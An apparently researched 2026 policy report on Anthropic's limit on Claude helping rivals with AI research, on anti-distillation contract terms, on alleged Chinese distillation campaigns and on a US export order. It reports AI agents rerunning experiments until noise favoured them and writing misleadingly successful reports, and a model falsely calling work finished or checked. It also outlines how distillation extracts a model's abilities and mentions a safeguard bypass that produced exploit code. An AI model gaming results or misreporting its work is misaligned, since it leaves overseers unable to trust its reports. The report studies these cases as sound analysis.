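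Another omission is that gains can compound. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a loop in which more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. If progress is accelerating, the leader gains more capability during a rival's 0.4-month delay than it would have a year earlier. The rival also starts its next project late. But a rival whose own models become good research assistants no longer needs Claude, and the institute notes that the loop could slow down as well as speed up.

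The formula also assumes that the rival can do all the work without the best AI model, only more slowly. This seems right for a large company with experienced engineers. But a new company where nobody has run a training job on thousands of chips might get stuck without good help, and its delay could be far longer than the formula gives. So the limit is likely to slow new entrants more than established competitors, who can also give the restricted tasks to staff and everything else to Claude.

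### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

Most of the evidence on overall speed-up comes from Anthropic. In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic gave three kinds of evidence that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress:

- **Capability scores.** Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks. The best version of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored 158.9. Both were above the earlier trend by a similar amount, whereas compounding gains should have put Mythos 5 further above it.
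- **Internal productivity measures.** These showed a meaningful acceleration, well short of a doubling and concentrated in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgment.
- **Automated research tasks.** The results were also on trend, but Mythos 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but one of the tasks, so they no longer rule out a large acceleration.

The capability scores are a weak test, since Mythos Preview had appeared only two months earlier and new research methods take time to show up in a finished model. The remaining evidence is Anthropic's internal measures. The company keeps most of them private for competitive reasons, so outsiders mostly have to trust its account.

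The estimate had not changed much by August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI assistance had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The illustrative case above, with an overall speed-up of 1.67 times, fits this. The last two rows of the table assume a larger effect than Anthropic had reported.

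Measures of individual output show much larger gains. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, which it called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times their usual output with Mythos Preview. Amdahl's law can reconcile such figures with a much smaller overall effect. If AI made all staff work four times as fast, but research as a whole went less than twice as fast, then staff work accounted for less than two-thirds of the time research took without AI. Alternatively, the staff may have overestimated their output.

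METR had raised that second possibility about an earlier survey. In its May 2026 review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, METR said the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get, as METR's own research had shown. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research with Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

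These criticisms make the size of the speed-up more uncertain in both directions. Small, badly framed surveys can exaggerate how much AI helps staff, but they are equally poor evidence that the help is small. METR had much better access for its November assessment, but the size of the speed-up remained unclear. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to combine it.

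Anthropic's newest measure is the share of its research and development that AI performs, rather than how long the work takes. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed publishing this share and gave a first estimate that Claude led about 26% of the work in August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree whose finest level had 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated each kind on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. Over 90% of the work reached at least the level of collaboration, and none was fully autonomous.

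These percentages are not estimates of f, because a task that Claude leads may have taken an hour or a month without it. But suppose the 90% of work in which Claude at least collaborates also accounts for 90% of unaided time. If research as a whole is less than twice as fast, AI must speed up that work by a factor of less than 2.25 on average. This would mean that AI helps with nearly everything at Anthropic, but only moderately with most of it.

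The 26% figure may be unreliable, mainly because one Claude model grades the work of others. But the share was below 1% on the same index in February. Even if the level is wrong, a rise of that size in six months suggests that AI's role is growing quickly, so a limit that delays rivals by days in 2026 could delay them longer in 2027.

### What AI agents can do without people

Anthropic measured staff working with AI. Two outside studies gave AI agents entire research questions, so their results show more clearly what kind of help a limit withholds.

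*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which summarizes a longer study by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of whether a model can rediscover a training method that humans had recently invented. In this method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and asked each to beat a strong existing baseline. Neither model had seen the paper describing the method.

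On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers adjusted for this and for other gains outside the rules. Even that 15% seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote up their results in a way that misleadingly suggested success. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and had apparently memorised the paper, also failed to match the human method.

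Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used broader questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. For each paper, they gave an agent the research question, six days, $3,000 in credits for AI models and further credits for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agent-written papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

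The agents' early ideas were close to the human authors' ideas. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, treated the failures as meaningful results, and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading AI-written work, but the scores were low enough that this bias probably didn't decide the outcome.

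The agents did all of the engineering without human help, and they ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the original fallback under Anthropic's limit. A rival who fell back to that model therefore still had an assistant that could build and run the experiments for an academic paper unaided. Building the software for a frontier training run is harder, so the gap between the two models may be larger for that work.

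Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, repeatedly try to improve a measured result without internet access. The most striking difference was between models, in how they chose experiments, how careful they were and how they interpreted noisy results. None of them found a fundamentally new method. So the best model may be much better than its rivals at improving known methods, which is most of what engineering for a large training run involves.

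Any model also speeds up work less when people have to spend time catching mistakes in its reports. When Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final Mythos 5, it found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it wrongly described work as finished or checked. In one case Claude called a software release healthy, then undercounted the resulting errors by a factor of 20. The fallback model's reports need checking too, and a rival who already has to check everything may not lose much more by using a slightly worse model.

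### Limiting help below the danger threshold

Anthropic limited this help after concluding that its model's ability to do AI research was below the company's threshold for dangerous automation of that research. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated the company's progress. METR's outside test of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, although the tests were too easy to set an upper bound on its abilities.

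The arithmetic helps show how both judgments could be right. In the illustrative case, AI makes research 1.67 times as fast, which is less than a doubling, but a rival with no AI help would need 20 months instead of 12. Giving a reckless developer that help would therefore save it eight months, which is a large advantage. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which supports worrying about speedups in this range.

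But this argument supports a much stronger limit than the one Anthropic adopted. In this example, a rival who can still use Opus 4.8 loses at most 1.3 months and keeps the other 6.7. If moderate help is dangerous in the wrong hands, Opus 4.8 poses most of that danger too, and Anthropic sells it without this restriction. Anthropic could reply that the older models were already available and that it has to start somewhere. A limit on the newest model also seems more worthwhile if Anthropic expects later models to help much more, because it can improve its classifiers before those models arrive.

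The fallback has also improved, because Anthropic designed it to use the most recent Opus model, and Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than Opus 4.8. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gave several models 24 hours to run experiments on one chip and find a way to compress a body of data as far as possible. Opus 5.5 scored 0.46, Fable 5.1 scored 0.44 and Fable 5.2 scored 0.50. At least on this one task, a user who fell back from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 would get slightly better help, though each attempt would cost more ($455 instead of $274).

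### What a blocked developer can use instead

A rival can avoid the fallback if another company sells a better model. On the Epoch AI version of the capabilities index, Fable 5 scored 162.5 at its launch in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.7, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. If the index is a fair guide to usefulness in AI research, a rival with access to GPT-5.5 Pro lost almost nothing when Anthropic's limit began.

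The index measures general ability, so Fable 5 could have had a real advantage in this kind of work that the index doesn't show. Any such advantage was short-lived. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners on 26 June, 17 days after Fable 5 appeared. Sol did better than Fable 5 in Epoch's rediscovery test. A partner that lost a tenth of a day for each day it waited for Sol would have lost less than two days in total, though OpenAI presumably didn't choose its most dangerous competitors as partners.

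Later models have stayed close in capability. In the Vals AI test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon produced a file about 8% larger than Fable 5.2's, at roughly a quarter of the cost, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly worse than Gemini. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the capabilities index together. Neither met the standard that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes for an employee doing Epoch's real tasks.

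It is harder to establish whether OpenAI and Google restrict help with AI research. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout model development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. OpenAI also said in July that Sol had helped carry out the later stages of training for a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Neither account mentions a limit on customers using Sol for the same work. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google reports in its card for Gemini 4 Argon that the model has not reached Google's capability levels for automating and accelerating machine-learning research. Google therefore has no obvious reason under its own thresholds to impose a limit, but Anthropic imposed one without reaching its threshold either.

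Researchers noticed and attacked Anthropic's policy within hours, and a visible restriction on GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would probably have drawn similar complaints. The lack of such complaints is some evidence that neither model has a comparable visible limit, but much weaker evidence that neither has a hidden one. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing one of its own research thresholds by late 2027, so Google may have to decide on a policy fairly soon.

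If OpenAI and Google adopted the same limit, or refused to serve a particular developer, that developer could still use open-weight models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. This is its latest estimate for general ability, up from about three months in October 2025.

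The lag differs by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, when the Chinese model GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models, and at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may better reflect how models perform on real work. Nobody seems to have published a lag for AI research specifically.

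With the illustrative speed-ups, a rival loses 0.4 months on a year-long project if the lag is four months, and a full month if the lag is ten months. These figures are for a limit on a single model. If every leading company restricted each new model as it came out, the open-weight substitute would always be behind, and the losses would keep adding up.

Even so, a developer that gets each level of AI help four months late can follow the same plan four months late, as long as its chips, money and staff are unchanged. It therefore never falls more than four months behind where it would have been, however strongly the gains compound. The maximum delay would grow only if AI help arrived later. A limit would also slow open-weight developers, and some of them may rely on distillation to keep up, so firm limits on both research help and distillation could extend the lag beyond four months.

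## Bans on building rival models and copying through model outputs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had terms of service forbidding customers to use their models to build competing ones before Anthropic built a limit on assistance into Fable 5. These terms are the companies' main legal basis for objecting to distillation, which can pass on a model's abilities far more directly than research help does.

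### What the clauses forbid

The broadest wording is in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Customers may not use Claude to develop competing products or services, including "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". The word "including" suggests that Anthropic counts training any model as competition, so a student who uses Claude to build a model that sorts bird photographs would be breaking the terms. A court might instead decide that the clause covers only models that compete with Claude. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls the clause "absurdly broad" and says that Anthropic could use it to restrict any kind of AI research.

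Anthropic's commercial terms, which cover businesses and API users, are narrower. As recorded in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, they ban using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves, and they ban helping anyone else to do so. The latest version of Anthropic's usage policy, which took effect on 12 November, forbids training other models on Claude's outputs without permission, whether or not those models compete with Claude, according to ConductAtlas's summary.

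OpenAI restricts how customers use its models' answers. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individuals to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's business agreement has a similar ban with two exceptions. Customers may train models that classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models, and they may fine-tune OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service. Output means anything the model returns, including code and advice, so the ban covers research help as well as distillation. The business agreement doesn't define "compete". OpenAI sells so many products that almost any general-purpose language model competes with one of them, and the ban widens whenever OpenAI enters a new market.

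Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* similarly forbid using the service to develop models that compete with it, and separately forbid attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models. Google's earlier *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) went further and prohibited developing "machine learning models or related technology" of any kind.

Few cases of enforcement are public. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude, citing its terms. OpenAI was an easy customer to identify, and it was one of the developers that least needed Claude because it had strong models of its own.

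### Why a contract mostly binds honest customers

A large American company that breaks these terms could lose its account, damage its reputation and be sued. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer who breaks the restrictions can owe damages for indirect losses such as lost profits, which the agreement otherwise excludes. The agreement normally caps damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but the cap doesn't cover wilful misconduct. A large company's lawyers will therefore probably tell its engineers to comply. A developer that signs up under a false name risks little more than losing the account. To recover damages, OpenAI would have to identify the developer, show how much the copying had cost, and collect the money, possibly from a company with no assets in the United States.

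Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them. Anthropic and OpenAI let customers own the outputs. A company that buys saved conversations from those customers may never have accepted either developer's terms. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct copying.

The clauses therefore most affect developers who follow rules, who are probably also more careful about safety on average. Anthropic recognised part of this problem in June, when it justified Fable 5's limit on help with frontier development as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

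### Bans by country and ownership

A developer can also refuse customers because of where they are or who controls them. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies controlled from countries where it doesn't sell Claude, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese company could no longer buy access openly through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. Anthropic cited national security. OpenAI and Google also restrict their services to supported countries.

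Ownership is easier to check than the purpose of a request, because company registers often record it and it doesn't change from one prompt to the next. The ban is also much stronger than Anthropic's later limit on Fable 5. In the earlier example of a 12-month project, a rival lost 1.3 months by falling back to an older model and eight months by losing all AI help. But the ban also cuts off Chinese-owned hospitals, which pose none of the danger, and rivals can still use open-weight models. It works only if Anthropic knows who its customers are, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported that thousands of them had lied.

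### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer uses a stronger model, usually called the teacher, to train another, called the student. The developer collects questions about whatever the student should learn, such as programming problems, and has the teacher answer them, often with its reasoning written out. The developer then discards the bad answers, such as code that doesn't work when run, and trains the student on the rest.

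During this training, the student receives a question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token the teacher produced. If p is 10%, the error is about 2.3, and if p is 90%, it is about 0.1. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the average error over a very large number of tokens. This makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's answers, and if the questions are varied enough, the effect carries over to questions outside the training data.

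The teacher can also help train the student without supplying answers to imitate, either by grading the student's own attempts so that training rewards the better ones, or by writing new tasks for the student to train on.

A developer who asks Claude for research help, such as how to build a training system, gets code that its engineers have to understand well enough to adapt and run. With distillation, nobody at the company has to know what makes a good debugging strategy or how Anthropic taught Claude to debug, because the student model learns it from the examples. Distillation prompts also look ordinary on their own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Any business might send that once, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

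Distillation still requires a reasonably capable student model, chips to train it on and people who know how to train models. A student trained only by imitation also tends to remain somewhat behind its teacher, and its developer doesn't learn from the copying how to build a better teacher. A developer that depends on distillation has to collect new outputs each time the teacher improves, which gives the teacher's owner more chances to notice the copying.

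### The February 2026 allegations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
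| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use |

According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from resellers that spread the traffic across many fake accounts. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so checking each account separately would have missed much of the activity.

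MiniMax accounted for almost 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. DeepSeek's requests were unusually varied. The company had Claude grade answers for use in training and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. It also asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from censored topics.

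Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax while it was still copying. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

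OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of copying. In February, it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal of security law and policy. In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024, as Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

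Beijing and Chinese laboratories have rejected much of this in what Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* calls "casual dismissals", and Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models. Still, several companies and agencies have made the same accusation, so it is hard to doubt that large-scale copying took place.

How much the copying helped is much less clear. Anthropic says the three developers' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but gives no measurement. It caught MiniMax copying Claude before MiniMax's new model came out, but published no estimate of how much Claude's answers improved that model. Just Security, which favours sanctions, says the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory's work.

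If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens of usable text, DeepSeek would have collected roughly 300 million tokens and MiniMax 26 billion. The first stage of training a large model uses trillions of tokens, so the copied text could not have replaced the data for that stage. The later stages, in which a model learns to reason or to work as an agent, need far less data, but of much higher quality, so even 150,000 good examples might make a noticeable difference there. Copying on this scale could therefore explain part of the developers' progress in the skills they targeted, but it is a poor explanation for their models as a whole.

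The uncertainty about how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress also matters for export policy. Anthropic argues that this progress doesn't show that chip controls fail, because some of it came from distillation, and that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still making this case in July, when it urged tighter controls. The argument is reasonable if distillation contributed a lot, but if it contributed little, the progress suggests that Chinese developers are managing well with the chips they have.

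### The US government's response

The most ambitious American proposal is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April 2026. As Just Security describes it, the executive branch would have 180 days to determine which organisations in countries of concern had extracted abilities from American models, and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers. Officials led by the Commerce Department would then vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List, the government's register of foreign organisations that American firms generally need a licence to supply. The president could also choose to freeze their property. Just Security considers this discretion useful because the president can offer to withhold sanctions if a laboratory stops copying.

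The bill would also produce official findings on the role distillation plays in each laboratory's work, evidence the public debate lacks. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the spending needed at $35 million through 2031.

Most of what the government has done so far is to gather information and issue warnings:

| Measure | Content | Status |
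|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Official findings, public list of attackers, possible sanctions | Approved 43–0 in committee on 22 April; not law by mid-November |
| White House memorandum NSTM-4, 23 April | Promises to share information with AI companies and explore penalties | Issued; imposes no penalties itself |
| State Department warnings, April | Alert other governments; formal message to Beijing | Reportedly sent |
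| Entity List action over distillation | Licence requirement for supplying the developers | None by mid-October |
| Joint agency advisory, September | Names six Chinese companies | Published; imposes no penalties |
| Joint report of two House committees, 20 November | Recommends imposing costs on illicit extraction | Recommendation only |

The source for the committee vote is The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a page that tracks the bill. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill, arguing in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that it would give the United States time to develop its models safely. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that months of speculation about the Entity List had led to no action by October.

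Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, already offers some evidence on how well a listing would work. It was on the Entity List before the agencies named it in September. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the Select Committee on China, notes that government evaluators have since called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. The listing may have slowed Zhipu, but it did not stop the company from building and publishing a strong model.

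Penalties also come late. Once a developer has published the weights of a model trained on Claude's outputs, other laboratories can build on it. According to an analysis cited by Just Security, this is already happening in China. Sanctioning the developer can't recall those weights, and it would also burden American companies, many of which use Chinese open-weight models in their products.

Better detection is a more modest step but could take effect sooner. A copier that Anthropic blocks can move to OpenAI or Google, so the companies need to warn one another quickly. They share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But according to a Just Security article, which cites an April report by Bloomberg, they hold back because they are unsure how much antitrust law lets competitors exchange. The article recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade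 Commission issue a statement like their 2014 one on cybersecurity, which said that antitrust should not block legitimate sharing. This would cost the government little and wouldn't depend on proving how much any lab gained from copying.

### Market protection and legitimate research

Critics say these restrictions also protect the companies that ask for them. When Anthropic made its February accusations, Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules make it harder for competitors to release models. Supporters of open models fear that officials who treat distillation as intellectual property theft could end up restricting open-weight models that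 weren't made through distillation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since researchers can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but objects that its definition of model extraction relies heavily on violations of terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and ban plenty of harmless conduct. The objection is serious given how broad Anthropic's consumer clause is. If federal sanctions depend on the terms, a company can change who is exposed to sanctions by editing its website. Maldonado would instead require deliberate account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract abilities.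 She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each organisation it lists, because much of that evidence would come from the accusing companies.

Her other main request is explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. A June amendment from Huizenga (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) describes some work on closed models as "a legitimate research method", distinct from extraction attacks. This statement of intent is helpful, but a safe harbour written into the law would protect researchers better because they could rely on it if a company accused them.

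The developers reply that they do not oppose distillation or openness in themselves. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used way for laboratories to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to fraudulent access on a huge scale and to copies that lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models is "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework, but has not explained how it would work.

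This is a good argument for action against the February campaigns but a weak one for the no-competition clauses, because those clauses, like the limit on Fable 5, apply equally to a competitor that uses its real name and has excellent safeguards.

Technical defences can affect researchers too. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic began restricting users' ability to edit conversation history, to make Claude's reasoning harder to extract. Safety researchers sometimes edit a conversation to see how a model's behaviour changes, so the restriction could hinder their experiments. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that don't make the product worse for legitimate customers, but it has published no figures on how many of them the restriction affects.

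A law could adopt Maldonado's narrower definition and lose little coverage. Anthropic alleges that all three developers used fraudulent accounts and extracted abilities systematically, so a law that required both fraud and systematic extraction would still cover every campaign in its February account. It would not cover the student with the bird photographs or the honest competitor, but Anthropic could still refuse to serve either of them under its own terms.

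## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Officials were worried about hacking, and none publicly connected the order to AI research. But the government had never before treated the use of an AI model as an export. If that is lawful, the government could restrict models' help with AI research the same way, and enforce the limits with criminal penalties instead of a company's terms of service.

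### From the letter to the withdrawal

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei. It required a licence before any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's offices as well as a customer in Toronto.

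Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that night it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

A report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, prompted the order. The researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. In the government's version, told by David Sacks and reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the order was a last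 resort against something close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on whether the bypass gave hackers anything new, since others could easily repeat its test and the government published nothing to contradict it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. But officials may have had other reasons. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that they feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic says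 nobody raised this with the company. If the report is right, the order was partly meant to prevent copying, though there is still no sign that it was about research help.

On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government trusted the approved users more than it trusted Anthropic's safeguards. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

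Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). It had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

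### Whether using a model is an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, normally imposes them through published rules. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, a faster tool that lets BIS privately notify one company that it now needs a licence. BIS has often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

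The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process of interagency review and public notice set out in the next part of that section. At a July hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't need one. That may be true of the letters in general, but it doesn't explain why Commerce could skip the notice requirement in the law it cited.

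The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the section against all foreigners. The government could argue that a ban on only a few countries would be easy to evade because a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Norwegian, though the officer could also evade the actual order by posing as an American.

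Even with a valid ground, Commerce could require a licence only for an export, and it isn't obvious what Anthropic exports when someone in Oslo asks Claude a question. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might try to control.

The weights fit export law best, since they are a file that someone can send abroad. But customers never receive them, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that these employees could include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

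The government's most promising theory is that some of Claude's answers count as technology under the export regulations, which define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Claude explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might qualify, and the user would plainly have received it. But the theory covers only some answers. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build.

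The letter restricted access to the running model, and this restriction conflicts with the government's earlier position. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this applies only if the user cannot download the software and does not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. Companies still rely on these opinions, which BIS had left on its website.

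The last condition gives the government an argument, because a language model's answers, unlike payroll software, can disclose controlled technology. But this again supports a control on particular answers, and most people who ask Claude something receive no controlled technology.

The government could also argue that access amounts to a slow transfer of the model because of the risk of distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Showing object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending them object code does count as an export. But distillation takes a very large number of answers, so the government's argument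 could support a limit on bulk use much more easily than a ban on asking one question.

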